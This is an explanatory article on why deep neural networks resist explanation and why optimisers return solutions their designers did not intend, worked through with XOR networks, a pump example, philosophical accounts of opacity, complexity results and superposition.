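# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain, and why optimisers return solutions their designers did not intend

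## What a deep network is and what an optimiser does

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Engineers decide how the units connect and how to score the results, but a computer sets the network's adjustable numbers by automatic search. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, write and translate text, and steer machines. The people who built a network can print every number in it but usually cannot explain why it gives a particular output. The search also returns whatever scores best on the stated criterion, even if that solution damages the system its designers wanted to improve. This second problem can arise wherever people hand a design over to an automatic search, not only with neural networks.

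### A network small enough to read

A neuron in a deep network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products and one more number (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Weights and biases are both parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but people in the field commonly call all of them "weights".

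The usual fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It returns zero for any negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The bias sets the threshold. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 outputs zero unless its weighted inputs add up to more than 1.

A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. The activations of one layer become the inputs of the next, and "deep" refers to the length of that chain. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), the standard textbook, explains that the layers before the output layer are called "hidden" because the training examples show what the output should be but not what those layers should do.

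Their chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* contains a complete network that fits on one line. The task is "exclusive or", XOR for short: output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and adding alone will not do it. The best such formula returns 0.5 for all four possible inputs, and stacking several of them in a chain does not help, because the chain collapses into a single multiply-and-add. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

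y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | First neuron | Second neuron | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at 0 unless both are on, when it becomes 1 and the output layer subtracts it twice, cancelling the first neuron's count of 2. This network has nine parameters: four input weights (all 1), two hidden biases (0 and −1), two output weights (1 and −2) and an output bias of 0. A reader can say what each one does and predict the effect of changing it without running the network. For example, changing the −2 to −1 makes the last row of the table 1, so the network computes ordinary "or".

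Modern networks do the same kind of arithmetic in enormous quantity. Mistral (2026), a French developer, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Mistral Large 4 model, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Reading all of them at one per second would take more than 33,000 years. The number of parameters is only part of what makes such a network hard to explain.

### Training as search

No one could fill in a trillion parameters by hand, so training does it. It starts from random values and a loss, which is a formula that turns the network's errors into a single number, smaller when the outputs are closer to the right ones. For XOR a simple loss is the squared difference between output and correct answer, averaged over the four inputs. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These slopes together are the gradient.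 Each parameter takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the whole procedure repeats:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

We can show this with one parameter by replacing the −2 in the network above with an unknown, c, that starts at 0. Only the input (1, 1) activates the second neuron, and for that input the output is 2 + c when it should be 0. The loss is therefore (2 + c)²/4 and its slope is (2 + c)/2. With a learning rate of 0.5, c moves from 0 to −0.5, then to −0.875, and reaches −1.99 after twenty steps. The procedure moves c towards −2 only because the loss decreases in that direction and is lowest at −2; no step refers to cancelling the case where both inputs are on.

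The result is much less tidy when all nine parameters move at once. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained a network of this shape on XOR, using a smooth S-shaped function (the sigmoid) in place of ReLU. They started every parameter at a random value between 0 and 0.1. The loss stayed near 0.25, the loss of a network that outputs 0.5 for every input, for about 70,000 rounds and then dropped. After training, the first hidden neuron had two weights of −6.05 and a bias of 2.36; the second had weights of −4.23 and −4.24 and a bias of 6.29; and the output layer had weights of −8.68 and 8.46 and a bias of −3.94.

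A patient reader can still work out what those numbers do. Running the four possible input pairs through the network shows that the first neuron is on only when both inputs are 0, and the second is on unless both inputs are 1. The output is high when the second is on and the first is off. This computes XOR, though not in the textbook way, with outputs of roughly 0.03, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.04. But this interpretation took some work for just nine parameters, and it holds only for that one run. Yang and colleagues list four more sets of values, quite unlike the first, which they found with a cruder method that changes the parameters at random and keeps the change if the loss falls. They add that infinitely many sets would solve the task.

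*Deep Feedforward Networks* warns that gradient descent would usually miss such clean whole numbers. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing directly how often training finds the readable version. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, they trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, each from its own random start. Only 296 got the loss below the very small value that counted as success, and their solutions were of six types. One type, with 34 networks, is the formula above after a change of scale (they coded the inputs as −1 and +1). About one successful run in nine therefore found the textbook mechanism, though with much larger output weights than anyone would write down. The researchers chose the task, the loss and the number of neurons, but which of the six types a given run ended in depended on its random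 start.

An optimiser is a procedure that searches for the solution that scores best on a stated criterion. Gradient descent and the random method of Yang and colleagues are both optimisers. The quantities an optimiser is allowed to set are called its design variables. These are the parameters in a network, but they may be lengths, schedules or speeds in other problems.

The same kind of search produces language models, which are networks that take in text and output a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The first round of training scores the network on how well it predicts existing text. A further round often uses reinforcement learning, where there is no correct answer to copy. The network produces an output or a series of actions, a test or a judge assigns a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.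 Mistral Large 4 had three more weeks of reinforcement learning after its preview version, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), and the company credits those weeks with better programming, better defensive security work and more efficient reasoning. Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the network's output, like the answer, and not a record of its internal activations.

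### The criterion and the intention

A loss or a reward is a criterion, the formula or test by which an optimiser scores solutions. Designers usually want something different and richer. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) call what the designers want the "ideal specification", the formula they write down the "design specification", and what the finished system does in use the "revealed specification". In their example, the designers want a robot to move a mug promptly without breaking anything. The formula might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise slowness or a wrong final position, which is close to what the designers want but not identical to it. The gap is wider for language models. Predicting the next word is a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for giving a sensible response to any prompt, and Rudner and Toner call it powerful but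 far from perfect.

The gap already appears in XOR. Suppose the two inputs come from two sensors and the designers want an alarm when the sensors disagree. Among the networks of Theiss and colleagues, 83 amount to another formula, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between the inputs. It agrees with the textbook formula on all four training inputs. But if both sensors read one half, the distance formula gives 0, as it should, while the textbook formula gives 1 and sounds a false alarm. The loss is the same for both formulas because it depends only on the four training inputs, where both are right. Those four points are the examined region here, meaning the inputs on which anyone compared the criterion with the intention.

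A solution that acts on a working system can do more harm than a false alarm. Imagine a water pump that delivers n litres per second when it turns at n thousand revolutions per minute, and that draws 200 + 100n³ watts. The energy per litre is then 200/n + 100n² joules. The first term is standing consumption per litre, which falls as the pump speeds up, and the second is drag, which rises. The plant runs the pump at 1,500 revolutions per minute and uses 358 joules per litre. An optimiser with one design variable, the speed, and one criterion, energy per litre, returns 1,000 revolutions per minute and 300 joules per litre, a saving of 16 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the water passing through the pump also cools its bearing, and below 1,200 revolutions per minute too little water flows to do this. The bearing overheats, and some weeks later the pump seizes.

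A solution conflicts with its system when the values it sets break something that the system needs but the criterion omits. This differs from an ordinary search failure, such as the 704 of the thousand XOR runs that failed to reach the target, where the problem was visible in the loss. The pump solution has the best available score, and checking it further against the same formula would not reveal the problem, because the formula has no term for bearing temperature.

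The engineers should have included the bearing, and with one pump and one known weak part they probably would have. This gets harder as the system grows, because a designer can only write a term for a need that somebody has thought of. Rudner and Toner point out that complex surroundings are hard to capture in simple equations, and that a system may meet situations its designers did not foresee.

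The definition also applies when the design variable is not a speed. A small neural network could replace the fixed setting, taking in water demand and temperature and adjusting the pump from minute to minute. The design variables would then be a few thousand weights, but the criterion would still be energy per litre and the bearing would still need water. Gradient descent may well find weights that slow the pump to 1,000 revolutions whenever demand is low, creating the same conflict between saving energy and supplying the bearing.

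The fault is harder to catch beforehand in the second solution. The first was a number with a plain meaning, and a mechanic who knew the bearing could object to "1,000 revolutions per minute" before anyone switched the pump on. In the second, the speed depends on all the weights together and differs for each combination of demand and temperature, so the mechanic can't spot a bad speed until somebody happens to try the network on a quiet night. Even the developers of language models have this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". It gives checking that the models do what it intends as one reason for trying to read them.

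## How size and depth make a network hard to explain

A mechanic who cannot tell from a network's few thousand weights how fast a pump will turn faces a problem that philosophers of science call opacity. In a widely used definition from 2009, Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements of it that matter for relying on its results. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person, so publishing a network's parameters does not remove it.

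Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2020. Functional opacity concerns the algorithm, structural opacity the software that implements it, and run opacity what happened on the hardware. The opacity of deep networks is mostly functional. A programmer can know every line of the code that multiplies and adds, and the chips can work without a fault, while nobody knows what algorithm the weights carry out.

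In 2024, Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, divided functional opacity further into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data produced its parameters. A network can be one without the other. The small sigmoid network that Yang and colleagues trained on XOR is not inference-opaque, because it can be read with some patience. But it is training-opaque, because nobody looking at its weight of −6.05 could say how four training examples led to that value.

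### Which properties cause opacity

Writers on the subject have blamed five properties of deep networks for making them hard to explain. Size is the number of parameters. Continuity means that the values inside the network vary smoothly instead of being only yes or no. Nonlinearity means that the output is not a plain weighted sum of the inputs. Instrumentality means that nobody has assigned meanings to the individual parameters. Incrementality means that training updates the parameters using one small batch of data after another.

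Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, that property is enough by itself to make a model opaque. He starts with two models. The first is a small decision tree, a nest of if-else questions, that returns 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is XOR again, applied to "red" and "box". The second is a small naive Bayes classifier, which estimates from the data how probable each feature is under each possible answer and then combines those probabilities.

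Naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees both become inference-opaque as they grow. With naive Bayes, a person can explain the verdict on a 100-word film review by saying that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones. As the reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory, and there may be no shorter list that supports the same verdict. A tree with a million nested questions is no easier to explain. But size does not make either model training-opaque, because each probability in a naive Bayes classifier, however many it has, is a frequency that anyone can recount from the data.

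Continuity alone doesn't make a network hard to explain, since naive Bayes classifiers work with continuous probabilities and are easy to explain. Nonlinearity alone doesn't either, because every decision tree is nonlinear, and a ReLU is no harder to understand than a tax that starts above a certain income. Søgaard argues that instrumentality, the use of quantities made out of other quantities, isn't the cause either, though it seems more plausible. He points out that science is full of such quantities, such as mass, which is volume times density, and that a tree with a question about mass in it is still easy to read. A hidden neuron may mix so many inputs that nobody can say what it stands for (and networks can store several features in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition), but he counts that as an effect of size.

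Incremental learning does not affect inference-opacity, because two identical networks are equally readable however they were trained. It does cause training-opacity when the result depends on the order of the examples. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if it was trained on thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, since another order could have led to other values. Søgaard mentions a tree-building algorithm, ID5R, that also learns incrementally but always ends with the same tree. A random start has a similar effect to a random order, as with the six types of XOR solution that Theiss and colleagues found.

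One objection is that deep networks have all these properties at once. Søgaard replies that other algorithms, such as random forests that learn from a stream of data, are also incremental and instrumental, and that small ones are readable. He has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and he offers "no small models are inference-opaque" as a bold hypothesis, but he does not claim to have proved that size is the only source of this opacity.

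Søgaard argues convincingly that size is sufficient to make a model opaque. His case against the other four candidate causes is weaker than it looks. When a long chain of ReLUs or a large mixture of inputs becomes unreadable, he attributes this to its size, not to the ReLUs or the mixing. By that reasoning, any property that makes a model unreadable only in large quantities would be counted as size. His test also adds properties to small models, so it can easily miss one that does little harm there but makes opacity grow faster as the model gets bigger.

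### What the network has picked up

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, distinguishes two kinds of opacity in deep networks. We may not understand how training changed the network's function, or what the network learned from the data. He thinks the second kind has no counterpart in other scientific models.

In 2014 Baldi and colleagues compared several kinds of program on simulated data from particle collisions, where the task was to tell the traces of a sought-after particle from background. Physicists normally help such programs by computing extra quantities from the detector readings, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Without this help, shallow networks and boosted decision trees did much worse. Deep networks did only slightly worse, so they had apparently worked out some equivalent of the extra quantities by themselves.

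Researchers can find out which quantity a network relies on without examining its weights. Chang and colleagues did this in 2018 by reweighting their simulated data until one chosen quantity had a flat distribution and carried no information. In one of their two cases, flattening the mass alone destroyed the network's ability to discriminate. They could do this because they knew which quantities to try. Boge worries about searches for a particle that no theory predicts, where physicists would not know.

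Søgaard objects that people say the same of other methods, including large ensembles of simpler models, so this opacity is not unique to neural networks. He seems to be right. In the physics comparison, deep networks extracted more from raw readings than boosted trees did, but that is a difference of degree. Boge, however, describes a problem that shrinking the network would not solve. He mentions Rydberg's formula for spectral lines, which contains one constant and two whole numbers. Anyone can see how the formula produces a wavelength, but it doesn't explain why an atom emits that light. Similarly, a reader can see how a small model's output follows from its input, but still needs knowledge of the world to understand what in the world the output depends on.

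### What depth can add

Depth is not among the five properties. The textbook XOR network is a good place to see its effect. Its formula depends on the two inputs only through their sum, so we can rewrite it in terms of their mean, x = (x₁ + x₂)/2:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

Between 0 and 1 the graph of t is a tent. It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and then comes down to 0 again. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, studied what happens when layers apply this function over and over. The output lies between 0 and 1 whenever the input does, and as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this is what allows one copy to feed the next. Two copies give the following:

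| x | t(x) | t(t(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | 2x | 4x |
| ¼ to ½ | 2x | 2 − 4x |
| ½ to ¾ | 2 − 2x | 4x − 2 |
| ¾ to 1 | 2 − 2x | 4 − 4x |

The first tent runs through all the values between 0 and 1 twice, once going up and once coming down, so the second copy produces two tents, each half as wide. Every further copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so k copies produce 2ᵏ pieces. Ten layers of two neurons each, with 61 parameters in all, produce 1,024.

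A network with a single hidden layer must be much larger to do this. Each of its neurons bends the graph at one point, so n neurons give at most n + 1 pieces, and making 1,024 pieces takes at least 1,023 neurons and over 3,000 parameters. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) quotes a more general formula that covers any number of inputs. Telgarsky's proof also counts pieces. Adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces gives at most a + b, while feeding one into the other can give a × b, so extra neurons in the same layer add pieces and extra layers can multiply them. Montúfar and colleagues describe a layer as folding the space of inputs, so that whatever the later layers compute appears in every folded part, much as one cut through folded paper leaves many holes.

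The shallow network still falls short when it only has to approximate the function. Telgarsky takes evenly spaced points with labels that alternate between 0 and 1, which the chain of tents classifies perfectly. A graph with p pieces can cross the halfway level at most 2p − 1 times, so it divides the points into at most 2p groups, each with a single answer. In any group of three or more, at least a third of the answers are wrong. With 1,024 points, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons therefore misclassifies at least 20 per cent of them. A recent survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), compares the theorem to older results that shallow logic circuits must grow exponentially to replace deeper ones.

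John Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can take it in all at once, which requires it to be linear and have few inputs. A linear model with very many inputs is not fathomable, but he still calls it intelligible because a person can inspect it term by term. On his account, deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible. In the first of two replies, Søgaard describes a small decision tree that returns "confident" if a naive Bayes classifier gives a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The tree is nonlinear and anyone can follow it, so linearity cannot be a requirement for fathomability.

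Søgaard's other reply is that a neural network can be rewritten as a decision tree, so only its size can make it harder to inspect than a tree. But rewriting preserves the function and can change the size, which is what matters on his own account. In the chain of tents, the network has 61 parameters, while a tree that splits on x needs a separate branch for each of the 1,024 pieces. It is also unclear which of the two sizes to count. Zerilli's term-by-term inspection reflects a real difference between linear models and deep networks. In a linear model, changing one input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, while in a deep network the effect depends on which neurons are on.

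This network is still easy to explain despite its 1,024 pieces, because "fold the interval in half ten times" describes it completely. The number of pieces measures the length of an explanation that lists every case. A much shorter explanation may exist when the layers repeat a simple rule, as they do here because Telgarsky chose the weights for that purpose. Training need not produce layers that repeat a simple rule.

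### How many pieces trained networks have

Training also seldom produces nearly that many pieces. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the pieces that a straight line through the input space crosses. They proved that, when a network is randomly initialised, the average number grows in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of how many layers those neurons form. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and repeated the count during training. The number fell slightly, recovered, and stayed within a small multiple of the number of neurons.

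A neuron adds a bend wherever its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To add many bends along a line, the sum has to cross the threshold many times, which takes either very steep slopes or careful coordination with the earlier layers. The tent network has both, and it is fragile. If an error in the weights keeps the peak of one tent below ½, the next layer has nothing to fold and the number of pieces stops doubling. When Hanin and Rolnick added modest random noise to the weights of a network like Telgarsky's, most of its structure disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never removes a piece, so randomly drawn weights have some chance of producing a network with very many pieces. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's result because that chance can be extremely small.

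Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, tested whether a harder task would produce more linear pieces. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. Their theory predicts 96²/2, or 4,608, pieces before training. The number rose during training, and rose more when there was more to memorise, but never exceeded a small multiple of that value. The formula of Montúfar and colleagues shows that a network of this shape can have at least 34,668,544 pieces. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that shallow networks had slightly more pieces than deep ones in some of these experiments.

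So the exponential growth in the tent example shows what depth permits, but it cannot explain why ordinary trained networks are hard to read. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may be useful more because it makes training work than because it allows more complex functions. However, their networks were small and fully connected. They expected the same of two other common designs but had not verified the details. Counting straight pieces also does not directly apply to language models, which contain operations with curved graphs.

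A number of pieces far below the maximum can still be large. The count rises steeply with the number of inputs, and a plane has only two. One hidden layer of 100 neurons that takes a 784-pixel picture as input divides the space of possible pictures into 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, about 10³⁰, for nearly any choice of weights. That is also too many to list, even with only one hidden layer. On the evidence of piece counts, Søgaard is right to blame size, as long as size includes the number of inputs.

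For a single input the list is unnecessary. Within one piece the network is a plain weighted sum, and Montúfar and colleagues explain how to recover the sum's weights by tracking which neurons are on as the input passes through the layers. This gives an exact formula for the output, but the formula is only guaranteed to hold within that piece. In Hanin and Rolnick's digit networks, the typical distance from an input to the nearest boundary was between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or roughly a thousandth of a unit for a network of 1,000 neurons. Crossing one boundary turns one neuron on or off, which may hardly matter, but a change large enough to be worth explaining is likely to cross many.

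### The cost of finding an explanation

Even a short explanation may take an enormous amount of computing to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines one type of model as more interpretable than another if questions about its individual outputs take less computing to answer. The paper considers models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

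One of their questions is which input values form a minimum sufficient reason, the smallest set that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. In the XOR network with input (1, 0), neither value is enough alone, since flipping the other would change the output, so the minimum sufficient reason is both values. If the network computes OR instead, the 1 is enough.

Finding such a reason is easy in a linear model. Suppose a lender approves a loan when 5a + 3b + c + d is at least 7, where each letter is 1 if the applicant meets a certain condition and 0 if not. An applicant who meets all four is approved. We can find out why by adding the conditions in order of weight, counting the rest as unmet, until the score reaches 7. The first condition guarantees only 5, but the first two guarantee 8, so those two are the minimum sufficient reason. A computer can do the same with a thousand conditions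 almost instantly. The method doesn't work with hidden layers, because an input can raise the output through one neuron and lower it through another, with a net effect that depends on the other inputs.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with their size. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take far longer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. For coNP-complete problems the quick check works for a "no": one counterexample settles it. The class #P deals with counting solutions, and most experts expect its hardest problems to be harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved the following:

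| Question about one output | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to flip it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these input values fix it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How few input values fix it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs given, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

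The decision diagrams here are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. Σ₂ᵖ is the class one level above NP. The extra level arises because someone who proposes three pixels as a sufficient reason must also show that no setting of the other pixels would change the output. A black-and-white picture of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁵ such settings, too many to try one by one.

In this table, multilayer networks are never easier than linear models or decision diagrams. Linear models are as hard as networks on counting, while decision diagrams are easier than both. These results don't fit a simple ranking by linearity, or the idea that networks are just trees written differently. If a computer could quickly convert any network into an equivalent decision diagram of manageable size, it could answer the first question for networks, and therefore solve every problem in NP, in polynomial time. Few experts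 believe this is possible.

These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, so Barceló and colleagues use parameterised complexity, a finer scale that treats features such as the number of layers separately from overall size. They prove that, on this scale, some questions about individual outputs are harder for deeper networks. This is better evidence than the piece counts that depth makes networks hard to explain, though it concerns how hard an answer is to compute, not how long the answer is.

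How hard an explanation is to compute can differ greatly from how hard a model is for a person to understand. A linear model might return 1 if more than half of its 1,001 inputs are on. When all of them are on, a computer immediately finds a minimum sufficient reason, but it consists of 501 values, which is no use to a human reader. Søgaard's point about size therefore holds even when the computation is easy. By contrast, if the ten-layer tent network is given the mean of 1,024 binary inputs, it returns 1 exactly when an odd number of them are on. Changing any input changes the output, so the only sufficient reason for any output is the complete list of 1,024 values, although the mechanism takes one sentence to describe. A theory based only on explanations in terms of inputs would give this network the worst possible rating. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion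 of interpretability.

These hardness results all concern the worst case. If the complexity classes really are different, as most experts believe, no method can be guaranteed to find the shortest reason quickly for every network of the given type. A particular trained network may be much easier, just as trained networks have far fewer pieces than the theory allows. A method that usually works, or that finds a nearly minimal reason, may be good enough in practice.

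Explaining a network by its internal mechanism runs into a similar computational difficulty. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and it is natural to require that it give the same output as the whole network for every input. Even checking this is hard in the worst case. The simplest candidate is a circuit that always gives the same answer. It matches the whole network only if no input changes the network's output, and determining that is as hard as the second question in the table, since the values already given in that question can be absorbed into the biases. Finding the smallest circuit is harder still because it also requires a search, and a network of 96 neurons has 2⁹⁶ possible subsets of neurons, about 8 × 10²⁸. Comparing a candidate circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs avoids the hard check, but it establishes agreement only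 for those inputs.

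## How networks spread concepts across neurons

A circuit is easiest to understand when each neuron in it stands for one recognisable thing, because a reader can then label the neurons and follow the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found some neurons like this in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some respond to curves at a certain angle, and others respond to dogs' heads. But they also describe neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

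A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting a visual property they share, such as a rounded outline. To check, researchers had a computer adjust images until one such neuron responded strongly. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common theme. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated features, is polysemantic. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to follow. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the connection between them could represent any of 25 relationships.

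The same network may show why such neurons exist. One of its layers has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing can't come from a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that mixing lets the network use fewer neurons. Few photographs contain both a car and a dog, so later layers can usually tell which one is present.

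The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training really produces such an arrangement. Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so they invented some. Their input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

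h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. The first line adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's value, to give h. The second line measures how far h extends along each feature's direction, adds a bias, and sets negative results to zero. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, each multiplied by the feature's importance.

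The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden number. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then means the first feature is active, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both are active and cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. The error is 2p² if the features share the hidden number, and p if the network keeps one feature and treats the other as always absent. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is one-fiftieth as large. The ReLU is essential because a readout that only multiplies and adds can never recover more than half of either feature's variance,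 however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that had two features to represent and only one dimension to represent them in. As they varied sparsity and the importance of the second feature, the best solution changed abruptly between ignoring that feature, having both features share the dimension, and using the dimension for the second feature alone.

Elhage and colleagues then tried 20 features and five hidden numbers, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles to each other and left out the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became sparser, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. These features formed opposite pairs at first,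 then other shapes as sparsity increased. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden numbers, the features formed small groups shaped like triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers think there is a good chance that this neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Take five directions of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. The amount that one active feature adds to another's reading is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. A bias of −0.309 cancels the effect on the neighbours. With active features at full strength, the readings are:

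| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the output for feature 1 is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The outputs for its neighbours are exactly zero, and the ReLU sets the other two, which are negative, to zero. Only the correct feature remains active, but its output is too small. Training corrects this by lengthening the directions. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature at full strength produces an output of exactly 1.

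The last row is much worse. Features 1 and 3 each read 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so it reads 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 although it is absent. A better readout would not help, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to exactly 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so the hidden numbers are the same as if feature 2 alone had been active at 0.618.

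The middle row has no such problem, which fits another result from the toy model. Training tended to put features that often occur together side by side when the model had too little room to store them at right angles. Features that never occur together tended to end up opposite each other.

The harm from false readings depends on how often they happen. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon with each feature active in 5 per cent of inputs, which means two or more are active in only 2.3 per cent. If the features are either 0 or 1 and the directions have the corrected length, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03. A network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average for the other three has an error of 0.14. But if each feature is active half the time, the same pentagon has an error of 1.5, against 0.75 for the simpler network. The scheme reduces error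 only when most features are absent most of the time. This seems plausible for language, since any one sentence is about very few of the things people write about.

The example also shows how reading one neuron at a time can mislead. Suppose feature 1 points along the first hidden number. That number is 0.309 when feature 2 or feature 5 is fully active, and also when feature 1 is active at 0.309. Someone who collected the inputs that raise this number would find three unrelated kinds and call the neuron polysemantic, but would miss the information it carries about features 3 and 4, which lower its value. We need both hidden numbers to tell the five features apart.

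The axes in this model are arbitrary, since rotating the pentagon doesn't change the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives each neuron a separate role. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared, sometimes alongside neurons that represented a single feature, as in InceptionV1.

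In these experiments, superposition depends on how many features there are per neuron and how sparse those features are, whereas Søgaard counts it as an effect of size. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. If they are right, adding neurons while the features stay the same should make individual neurons easier to interpret.

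### Storing and computing

Five directions in a plane can't all be close to perpendicular, so the pentagon makes large errors. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles, but when m is large, it has room for far more if we allow small deviations. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is a sum of m small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. The chance that it lies outside ±ε is less than 2e^(−mε²/2). Counting the pairs shows that about e^(mε²/4) directions can fit without any pair exceeding the limit. For ε = 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, the formula gives about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions. Doubling the dimension squares the number, giving nearly 500 million in 8,000 dimensions.

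However, small overlaps add up when several features are active. To keep the total below ε with k active features, each overlap must be below about ε/k, which multiplies the number of dimensions in the formula by k². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a linear readout can't do much better if it must work for every combination of k features. The number of neurons must therefore grow almost as fast as k², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Doubling the number of stored features requires few extra neurons, while doubling the number active at once almost quadruples the number of neurons needed. More elaborate decoding methods need neurons only in proportion to k, but a single neuron in the next layer can't run them. Garg and colleagues show that such a neuron's bias and ReLU add little to a linear readout.

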